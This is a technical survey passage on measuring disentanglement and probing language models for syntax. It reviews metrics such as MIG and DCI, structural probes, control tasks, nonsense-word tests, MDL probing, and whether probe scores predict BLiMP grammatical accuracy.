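A metric can be tested by constructing a representation whose quality is known and then scoring it. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, did this for five metrics. The β-VAE metric gave 0.9967 to a representation in which each of three coordinates copies one of two factors, chosen by coin toss for every example. The FactorVAE metric gave a perfect 1 to a representation in which each coordinate is a sum of all three factors with nearly equal weights, such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. SAP gave 0.98 to a representation of two factors with an extra coordinate that mixed both, because a straight line fits that mixture badly.

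Metrics can also give low scores to well-disentangled representations. If the coordinates are v₁¹⁵ and v₂¹⁵, each holds exactly one factor, but SAP gives 0.32. DCI disentanglement is only 0.6 for 11 coordinates that each have an importance of 0.8 for their own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. The entropy in the formula adds up the ten small leaks and penalizes them like a serious one.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues concluded that only MIG passes both kinds of test. But they judged it by whether each factor has a single coordinate, which is what MIG was built to measure. Carbonneau and colleagues stored angles as a sine and a cosine, which is sensible because it avoids a jump at 360 degrees, and MIG scored this encoding 0.0. DCI with a random forest as the predictor scored it 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness. A syntax variable with dozens of coordinates would probably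 have a MIG near zero even if it carried only syntax, so MIG is a poor choice for the models in this field.

Carbonneau and colleagues call DCI with a random forest the best all-round metric, though it is slow and needs careful tuning. With a linear predictor, DCI scored pure noise above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. They also used each metric to choose among 36 settings of a β-VAE. The rankings often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, so two researchers using different metrics would have picked different models.

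Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) scored ten constructed representations in *Enriching Disentanglement*, and the table includes six of them. DCI-D is the disentanglement score, and DCI-C is the completeness score.

| Representation | Factors separated? | β-VAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI-D | DCI-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | no | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rotated | no | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
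| Misaligned | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separated, nonlinear | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | yes, but empty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | no | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The name of the misaligned case suggests that each factor sits cleanly in a part meant for another, as if the meaning variable held the syntax and vice versa. Four of the five metrics give this case a perfect score because they measure how cleanly coordinates match factors, regardless of which variable was supposed to hold which factor.

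### Proposed repairs

Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed 3CharM, a metric that pairs each factor with its own coordinate. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, also enforce one-to-one pairing. They do so because most metrics assign each factor to the coordinate most informative about it, so one coordinate can end up representing both colour and shape.

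Their second objection is more serious for language. Suppose a sentence is passive exactly when coordinates 1 and 2 have different signs. Neither coordinate alone reveals anything about voice, but the pair determines it. A metric that compares single coordinates with factors would miss this relationship. Mahon and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to predict a factor from all coordinates, train another without the coordinate paired with that factor, and use the drop in accuracy as the score. With β-VAE on a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the accuracy with all coordinates was 99.8% and the drop was only 8.0 points, so nearly all the information was also available in the other coordinates. The same test for leakage works if one removes a whole syntax variable instead of one coordinate.

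They supported the new metrics by testing whether they predict how well a classifier recognises new combinations of familiar features. Their other metric, the accuracy of the single paired coordinate, correlated with the classifier's performance at 0.85 over three datasets, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.46 for DCI disentanglement. But the classifier's performance was close to guessing on two of the datasets, so the overall correlation may partly reflect differences between datasets. On the third, where some models succeeded, the metric's correlation was 0.85, only slightly higher than 0.82 for DCI completeness and 0.80 for MIG.

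Zhang and Sugiyama start from a logical definition instead. Part A of a representation is separate from factor 2 if, with factor 1 fixed, changing factor 2 doesn't change part A. Their metric fixes one factor, varies the other and measures how much the part changes, for example by its variance. A perfect score guarantees separation, and each part can have many coordinates, so the metric suits syntax and meaning variables better than the metrics above. An empty representation also gets a perfect score because it never changes, so they measure informativeness separately. A random representation scores 0.78 on the variance version, so raw scores need to be compared with a random baseline. The metric also needs examples of the same meaning in many forms and the same form with many meanings, which sentence datasets rarely contain.

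Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the metrics under less ideal conditions and found that none was reliable in all of them. Much of their evidence concerns the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. MCC stays at 1.0 when a representation keeps one factor and drops all the others. When the factors are strongly correlated, MCC rises as high as 0.97 for a mixed representation, while DCI disentanglement errs in the opposite direction and falls towards zero at slight mixing. The most robust measure was R², the share of a factor's variance that a probe on the whole vector explains. But R² can't distinguish a separated representation from a rotated one, so it avoids the other metrics' errors partly because it doesn't measure separation.

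### Why natural sentences fit the metrics badly

*Syntax has many possible values.* Computing a β-VAE score for syntax requires many pairs of sentences with identical syntax and otherwise random content. A program can write these from templates, but even the POS dataset, with five words per part of speech, has 295 structures. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) argues that disentanglement measures assume known factors, each ideally in one dimension, and that neither assumption holds for complex concepts learned from natural data. One could score simpler properties instead, such as voice, tense or the number of clauses, but the score would not show where the rest of the syntax is encoded.

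*The variables are large blocks.* Syntax and meaning variables often have dozens or hundreds of coordinates, and the internal vectors of large language models have thousands. With so many, some will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many coordinates as samples, and warn that studies of language models often have more coordinates than samples. The warning is right, but the ratio of coordinates to samples exaggerates the problem. By their own formula, the chance score is roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n samples, so it hardly depends on m. For a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives about 0.2 with 400 sentences and nearly 0.6 with 50. They recommend also scoring a random representation of the same size, which takes almost no extra work.

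Extra coordinates also distort DCI. As the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the disentanglement score of a mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, even though the factors were no less mixed. A language model tested on five grammatical properties has hundreds of coordinates per property.

Measuring the mutual information between a whole block and a factor would avoid the search for single coordinates, but the estimates are unreliable in many dimensions. *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (Colombo, Staerman and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the distributions of whole vectors for each value of an attribute. This works with blocks, but the attributes tested, such as the author's gender, have only two values. The paper also cites evidence that an adversary can fail completely during training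 while a new classifier trained afterwards still recovers the attribute. The adversaries in DSS-VAE have the same weakness, so if they failed to find words in the syntax variable, the words could still be there.

Syntax and topic are correlated in real text. Recipes, for example, contain many more commands than news reports do. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies spurious correlations between sentence patterns and subject areas in language models. Such correlations lower the score of even a perfect representation. Suppose half of all sentences come from recipes and half from news, and that 80% of the recipe sentences and 20% of the news sentences are commands. One coordinate records only whether the sentence is a command, and the other records only the topic. The command coordinate has 0.69 nats of information about sentence form, but the topic coordinate also has 0.19 nats, because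 the topic predicts the form. The information gap is therefore (0.69 − 0.19)/0.69, or 0.72 instead of 1. Someone who didn't know about the correlation would wrongly conclude that the representation mixes syntax and topic.

The same problem affects methods that compare whole groups of sentences. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) measures how far apart a language model places different subject areas. It takes 1,024 texts per area, averages each text's final-layer vectors into one point, and computes three distances between the resulting clouds of points. Since subject areas also differ in sentence structure, a large distance could come from either subject or structure. The three measures have no common scale, and their values aren't comparable between pairs of areas, so the paper reports only the change relative to a baseline model, which is a sensible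 precaution for any of the metrics above.

A more practical approach is to stop trying to match coordinates with factors. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) accepts that some factors, such as a dog's colour and breed, can't be strictly separated in natural data. It trains a small probe to predict one factor, applies a transformation that changes another, and measures how much worse the probe performs. For sentences, one could train a probe to predict the topic, turn the sentences into the passive and see whether the accuracy falls. The test doesn't need a list of all the factors and works with blocks of any size, but it depends on transformations that change form without changing meaning, and on probes that learn the property they are meant to detect.

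## Probing for syntax: control tasks and nonsense sentences

A probe learns to predict a linguistic property, such as part of speech or voice, from a frozen representation. Unlike a disentanglement metric, it needs labels for only one property at a time and works on ordinary sentences. But a probe can also score well by memorising the answers for particular words, or by guessing the grammar from the meaning or from which words occur near each other.

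### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the best-known syntactic probe. It tests whether distances between a model's word vectors match distances in the parse tree, and it works as follows:

1. Run a sentence through the frozen model and take one layer's vector hᵢ for each word.
2. Multiply the vectors by a matrix B, the same for every sentence, and compute the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² for each pair of words.
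3. Train B so that this number matches the number of links between the two words in a dependency tree. The loss is the absolute difference, averaged over the word pairs in each sentence.
4. On new sentences, join the words into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.
5. Count the percentage of correct links that appear in this tree. This is the attachment score. It ignores the direction and label of each link.

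In "the dog bit the man", the correct links are the–dog, dog–bit, bit–man and man–the. Suppose B turns each word's vector into two numbers: (0, 1) for the first "the", (0, 0) for "dog", (1, 0) for "bit", (1, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for the second "the". The squared distance between "dog" and "man" is (0 − 1)² + (0 + 1)² = 2, which is correct because the path between them has two links. The table gives the squared distances for all ten pairs, with the correct number of links in brackets.

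| | dog | bit | man | the (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (1st) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 5 (3) | 8 (4) |
| dog | | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 5 (3) |
| bit | | | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| man | | | | 1 (1) |

The four pairs at distance 1 connect all five words, so they form the spanning tree. They are also the four correct links, so the attachment score is 100% even though three of the distances are wrong. If "man" and the second "the" swap positions, the shortest distances join each word to the next one in the sentence. The tree then links "bit" to "the" instead of "man", and the score falls to 75%. Always linking neighbouring words, without using any grammar, would also score 75%.

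With four dimensions instead of two, all ten distances could be right. Each link would get its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't match the number of links in every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each has to be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from the other two, so every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three words. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better and left the reason open.

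They trained and tested the probe on hand-parsed newspaper text. ELMo, in the table below, is a 2018 language model built from LSTM layers.

| Source of the tree | Attachment score |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after a network with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
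| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The network with random weights is the appropriate baseline because it mixes information from neighbouring words without having learned anything about English. BERT-large closes (82.5 − 59.8) / (100 − 59.8), or 56%, of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. Scores stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 output dimensions, far fewer than the 1,024 in BERT-large's vectors. That is consistent with syntax occupying a small part of the representation, but the probe doesn't test whether the same part also holds meaning.

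### Random labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk by giving probes a task unrelated to language. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 real tags, sampled according to the real tags' frequencies. If "dog" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test text gets that tag. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

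Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, and a bilinear probe does the same for pairs of words. The other probes are neural networks with hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Links | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
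| Linear (bilinear for links) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Hewitt and Liang give the bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7 in their running text, but that figure is for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training.

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer have almost the same tagging accuracy, but the linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence that ELMo's vectors are arranged by part of speech. The network with a hidden layer can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, including a nonsensical one, so its 97.3% could come largely from identifying each word and recalling its usual tag, which the linear probe is much worse at. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the network's selectivity to 16.6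 and left its accuracy at 97.2%, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for the real task.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. The linear probe's tagging accuracy is 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on the network with random weights. The second layer is therefore less accurate than the first and barely better than the random network, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer and the random network, and that probes exploit this.

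Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that memorising is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't have to be bad at it. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model for the label instead of training a classifier on the model's vectors. It got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They therefore question the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the representation. This objection weakens comparisons between different kinds of probe more than it weakens Hewitt and Liang's comparison of the linear probe with the network, because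 those two probes read the same vectors.

The control task rules out memorised words, but a highly selective probe may still rely on meaning or word order. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, and it goes too far in taking a high value as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the probed property.

### Invented words

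Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences with normal grammar but very little meaning, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took one-syllable invented words that look English and added regular endings, which gave 2,377 forms labelled by grammatical type. In the test sentences of a hand-parsed corpus of web text, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random invented words of the same type, keeping the function words, word order and correct tree. For example, "The dog bites the man" might become "the blick sprabs the dorf". They didn't replace past-tense verbs, so some real content words remained.

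They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). They scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The perceptron probe computes distances in the same way but is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree, and they scored it by attachment.

With the perceptron probe, the three models' attachment scores fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of a probe that saw only fixed word vectors and word positions. With the structural probe, the models kept less of their lead over the baselines. One baseline ignores the words and returns the most common links for sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored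 0.580, below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next. Baselines do well partly because the trees are simple. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, but over a billion with them.

They conclude that the probes use meaning as a clue to syntax, but they draw no conclusion about what the models know. The probes never saw invented words in training, so their lower scores on nonsense sentences may come from a weakness in the probes. Training them on nonsense sentences too would be fairer, but there were too few invented words for that.

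The way the models process unfamiliar words may also be part of the reason GPT-2 fell below the baselines. The models split rare words into fragments, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the first fragment's vector for the whole word. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first fragment of "sprabs" can't reflect the final "s" that marks the word as a verb. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions, so their vectors can reflect the ending.

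Another reply is that meaning legitimately helps with parsing. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", for example, only the meanings of the words tell a reader that "with a spoon" belongs with "ate" and not with "mango". A reader who ignored meaning would parse worse, so a lower score on nonsense sentences doesn't show that a model lacks syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept this for parsers, which are built to parse real text, but they object to using probe scores as evidence that a model has learned syntax as something distinct from meaning.

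The reply works for BERT, whose designers never claimed to separate syntax from meaning, but not for a syntax variable, which is supposed to hold the form of a sentence without its content. If a probe on that variable does much worse on invented words, either the variable contains meaning or its encoder needs familiar words to work out the form. The probe's score on invented words is more informative than the drop, because the probe can't have got that score from the meanings of the replaced words.

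### Distance between words

A probe can also score well by favouring words that stand close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe and an extension of it on BERT-large and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2. They generated 80,000 sentences, controlling the distance between subject and verb and the depth of clause nesting. In "the mouse quickly and silently moves", for example, the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without changing the grammatical link between them. A gap of three words lowered the probe's accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

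A noun between subject and verb caused a different error. In "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Deep nesting also lowered accuracy. For words ten links below the root in natural sentences, the probe did no better than the model's raw vectors used without any training. Overall, though, the probes were far more accurate than a baseline that used only word distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues name several possible causes of the errors. For example, most linked words in the training data are neighbours, and the models may not represent every tree correctly.

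They also found that a word's predictability in context had almost no effect on accuracy, and they expect probes to be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. This can be consistent with the drop in accuracy on invented words, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar vector and an invented one doesn't.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, calculated a separate attachment score for each of 42 grammatical relations, such as subject or direct object. The scores varied widely. For BERT-base, three quantities explained 74% of the variation: the average distance between the linked words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that can be the head (the word the other one depends on). Doubling the typical distance was associated with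 a score about 17 points lower. The same pattern appeared in four other models.

The third quantity matters most for interpreting what the probe has found. At equal distances, the probe scored lower on relations with more varied heads, whereas an abstract representation of "subject of" would work equally well for any verb. Vigneaux and colleagues read the lower scores as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. But they could also reflect a limit of the probe, since only one was trained per layer. The data are also all English.

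An experimenter can control for a surface cue by building it into the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes score higher than this control. For a probe that predicts the type of a sentence's syntax tree, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels among sentences of equal length.

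Another solution is to hold the probe's target constant. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) uses 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, the subject and verb of the inner clause ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in the dependency tree, so a structural probe that had learned only tree distance should give the same distance each time. In most layers of each of the 13 models tested, the probes gave a shorter distance for "he ate" than for "him eat", and a longer one for "him to eat".

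The intervening "to" explains the longer distance, but word distance can't explain the shorter one, because "he ate" and "him eat" are both pairs of adjacent words. Chen and Chin attribute the pattern to phases, units that some generative linguists believe the grammar completes one at a time while building a sentence. A simpler explanation is that "he ate" is a far more typical subject and verb than "him eat" in the probe's training text. To rule out such cues, Chen and Chin kept the words of the question the same but replaced the internal vector of the outer verb ("think", for example) with that of a verb from another version. If phases are responsible, this should change the distance between the inner subject and verb in one direction and the distance between the question word and the inner subject in the other. That happened in 8 of the 13 models, so the evidence for phases is suggestive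 but incomplete. The differences are also small, about 5% to 20% of the baseline distance. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on this structure, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) addresses the same question for syntactic probes in general.

### The information argument

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which concerns what it means for a representation to contain syntax at all. Let S be a sentence, R its representation and T a syntactic property, such as a word's part of speech. Their argument has three premises:

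1. The model computes R from S alone. Processing can't add information, so R has at most as much information about T as S does.
2. Different sentences have different representations. In principle, one could therefore recover S from R, so R has at least as much information about T as S does.
3. The amount of syntax in a representation is its mutual information with T.

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much syntactic information as the plain text. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights. Almost any representation then contains syntactic information, and showing that a particular one does is not evidence of what the model has learned.

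The first premise holds for any frozen, deterministic network. In a VAE, the encoder's sampling adds noise, which can only remove information.

Pimentel and colleagues defend the second premise with a counting argument. There are countably many possible sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share exactly the same vector, if one ignores the limited precision of computer numbers. This is convincing for the internal vectors of a large language model, but it fails for a collapsed variable and for VGVAE's meaning variable, which ignores word order. Even so, an unordered list of words usually identifies the sentence, and therefore its tree, because few sentences in a real corpus consist of exactly the same words as another.

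The third premise is the weak one. Encrypting a book with a fixed, reversible cipher preserves the text's mutual information with the book's grammar, but nobody would say that the encrypted text represents grammar. People want to know whether the information is in a usable form. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and recommend that future work measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

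They also use a probe's loss to put a lower bound on the mutual information, H(T) − H_q(T|R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before seeing the vector R and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss in bits. A lower loss gives a higher bound, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however large. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, which Hewitt and Liang had treated as alternatives.

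Their experiments show how loose this bound can be. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. By the second premise, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet in Turkish the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText only 0.23. BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages, although the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. On the harder task of labelling dependency links, BERT's largest gain over fastText was 12%, in English.

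### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how easily a probe can extract labels from representations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of many words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too. The total, called the description length, is short if a simple probe, or one trained on few examples, predicts the labels well.

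Voita and Titov calculate the cost of the probe in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights:

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a representation, yᵢ is its label, α is a prior over the probe's weights, and β is the distribution of those weights after training. This is the VAE objective with its sign reversed and the probe's weights in place of the latent variable.

With the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never has to send the probe. She sends a small first block uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, and they both retrain it on everything sent so far. Suppose Alice needs to send the voice of 1,000 sentences, half of them passive. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. Take two representations from which a probe eventually predicts voice with 95% accuracy. With the first,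 100 examples are enough to train the probe, and the remaining 900 labels take about 0.29 bits each, for a total of 358 bits. With the second, the probe stays at chance until it has been trained on 500 examples, and the total is 643 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but voice is much easier to extract from the first representation.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data and control task, using the probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the variational code lengths in kilobits. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

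| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies on real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but random tags take 5.5 times as many bits as real ones. The two measures disagree at layer 0, where selectivity is negative because the probe is more accurate on random tags, yet the real tags still have the shorter description. Description length gives the more sensible result here, because real tags follow regularities that random tags lack.

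Code lengths also stayed stable across ten settings of the probe's size, so a sensible comparison doesn't require tuning the probe. But code length still depends on the type of probe and the number of labels, so it is only useful for comparing representations or label sets under the same conditions.

### Probing a meaning variable for leftover syntax

Researchers who claim that a model separates syntax from meaning often want to show that the meaning variable holds no syntax. A natural test is to train a probe to predict, say, voice from the meaning variable and report that it fails. Suppose half the sentences are passive and the probe is right 52% of the time. By the lower bound above, the variable has at least 0.001 bits of information about voice, but it could have as much as 1 bit, the maximum.

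A probe can easily miss a lot of information. When voice depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, as in the example from the previous section, a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing if the coordinates are symmetric around zero. A small network with a hidden layer would get nearly every sentence right. So a failed linear probe might mean only that voice is encoded in a form the probe can't detect. The comparison between BERT and fastText shows that even large, carefully chosen probes can miss information that is certainly present.

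A probe's failure to find voice in the meaning vectors is more convincing if the experimenter has tried several types of probe and added training data until the scores stopped rising. The experimenter can also add a weak, known signal for voice to the vectors and check that the probe finds it. If it does, the probe would probably have detected real leakage of similar strength and form. Description length is better than accuracy for this purpose because it also reflects information that a probe extracts slowly. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) measures description length with the online code in a similar situation, where training was supposed to remove personal attributes from the representations.

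In a VAE, the average KL term is also an upper bound on the variable's information about voice. This bound is useful only when the KL term is very small, because a meaning variable needs many bits to record what a sentence is about, and voice takes up at most one of them.

A probe can succeed on the meaning variable even if the variable doesn't store grammatical form. It may predict the depth of the syntax tree from sentence length, or the subject from who did what. The right baseline is therefore the score of a probe that sees only the sentence's length and an unordered list of its words. If the probe on the meaning variable clearly beats that baseline, and still does when the test sentences contain invented words, syntax has almost certainly leaked into the variable.

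## Do probe scores predict grammatical behaviour? A test on 32 models

A probe can show that grammatical information is readable from a model's vectors, but the model may not use it. If models do use it, those whose vectors encode syntax trees more clearly should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Ananth Agarwal, Jasper Jian, Christopher Manning and Shikhar Murty of Stanford University tested this prediction in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). Manning co-invented the structural probe, so the test does not come from opponents of probing.

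### The benchmark and the probes

The researchers measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, and only one is grammatical. A program built the pairs, and English speakers then validated them, according to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Here are four pairs:

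| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. |
| Filler-gap dependency | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |

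The 32 models have openly available weights and range from 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, process text from left to right. Seven process it in both directions, and four are versions of T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. These last eleven don't assign an ordinary probability to a whole sentence, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words.

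The researchers trained three syntax probes on automatically parsed newspaper text. The first, the structural probe from the previous section, is trained to predict distances in the dependency tree. The second has the same target but can only rotate the vectors and rescale each coordinate. The third, the head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of the link right. For each model and probe, they chose the layer where the probe worked best on newspaper text, then ran the probe on the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair.

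A well-trained model might have better vectors for every purpose, which would raise both its probe score and its BLiMP score even if syntax trees played no part in its choices. To measure this general quality, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe that predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part-of-speech tag. A word's GloVe vector is the same in every sentence, so the task requires information about words but none about trees. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten sentences in very different contexts for each of 500 words. The control probe's output for a word hardly changed from one sentence to the next.

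### A slope close to zero

Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

If probe scores predict behaviour, the slope β₁ should be clearly positive. The p-value in the table is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score accounts for, with a correction that can push it slightly below zero. The control probe appears twice because the researchers trained it on the best layers for two of the syntax probes.

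| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Models that score 10 points higher on a structural probe have, on average, BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher, and the probe score accounts for about 5% of the differences between models. No syntax probe reaches the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05; only a control probe does.

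The researchers repeated the analysis for each of 13 grammatical phenomena, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement gave a significant result, with an adjusted R² of 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the rotation probe. The head-word probe gave no significant result for any phenomenon. For subject–verb agreement, which should depend heavily on syntactic structure, the slopes of all three syntax probes were slightly negative.

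Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the anaphor result is spurious, because the control probe predicts irregular forms about equally well (adjusted R² of 0.299). But the control does not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression changes the structural probe's slope only from 0.165 to 0.168. Choosing between irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" is also largely a matter of vocabulary, so a probe for information about words could well predict it for a good reason. The anaphor result is unexplained, but this argument does not show that it is spurious.

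### The decisive link

A tree score counts every link in the sentence, while a BLiMP pair usually depends on one. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model has to link the verb to "prints" and ignore the singular "vase" in between; otherwise it may prefer the wrong verb form, "aggravates". The researchers therefore took four difficult sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, and checked whether the structural probe found the link each pair depends on. They discarded pairs where the parser's conventions put no link between the relevant words, leaving 236 to 972 pairs per set.

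In three of the four sets, the probe and the model either both succeeded or both failed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models. The paper's introduction presents this as the match rate when the probe finds the link, but the rate also counts sentences on which both fail.

The match rate is hard to interpret without the success rates of the probe and the model. If the probe finds the link in half the sentences, unrelated outcomes will match 50% of the time, whatever the model's accuracy. If the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50% of pairs, the match rate can't exceed 60%, even if the model succeeds only where the probe found the link. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy where the probe found the link with its accuracy where the probe missed it.

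Another problem affects the 21 models that read from left to right. Such a model sets the probabilities of "aggravate" and "aggravates" after reading "vase", before it reads the verb. The probe tests for the link between "prints" and "aggravate" using the verb's vector, which the model computes afterwards. A missing link in that vector is therefore weak evidence about what information the model used to choose between the two forms.

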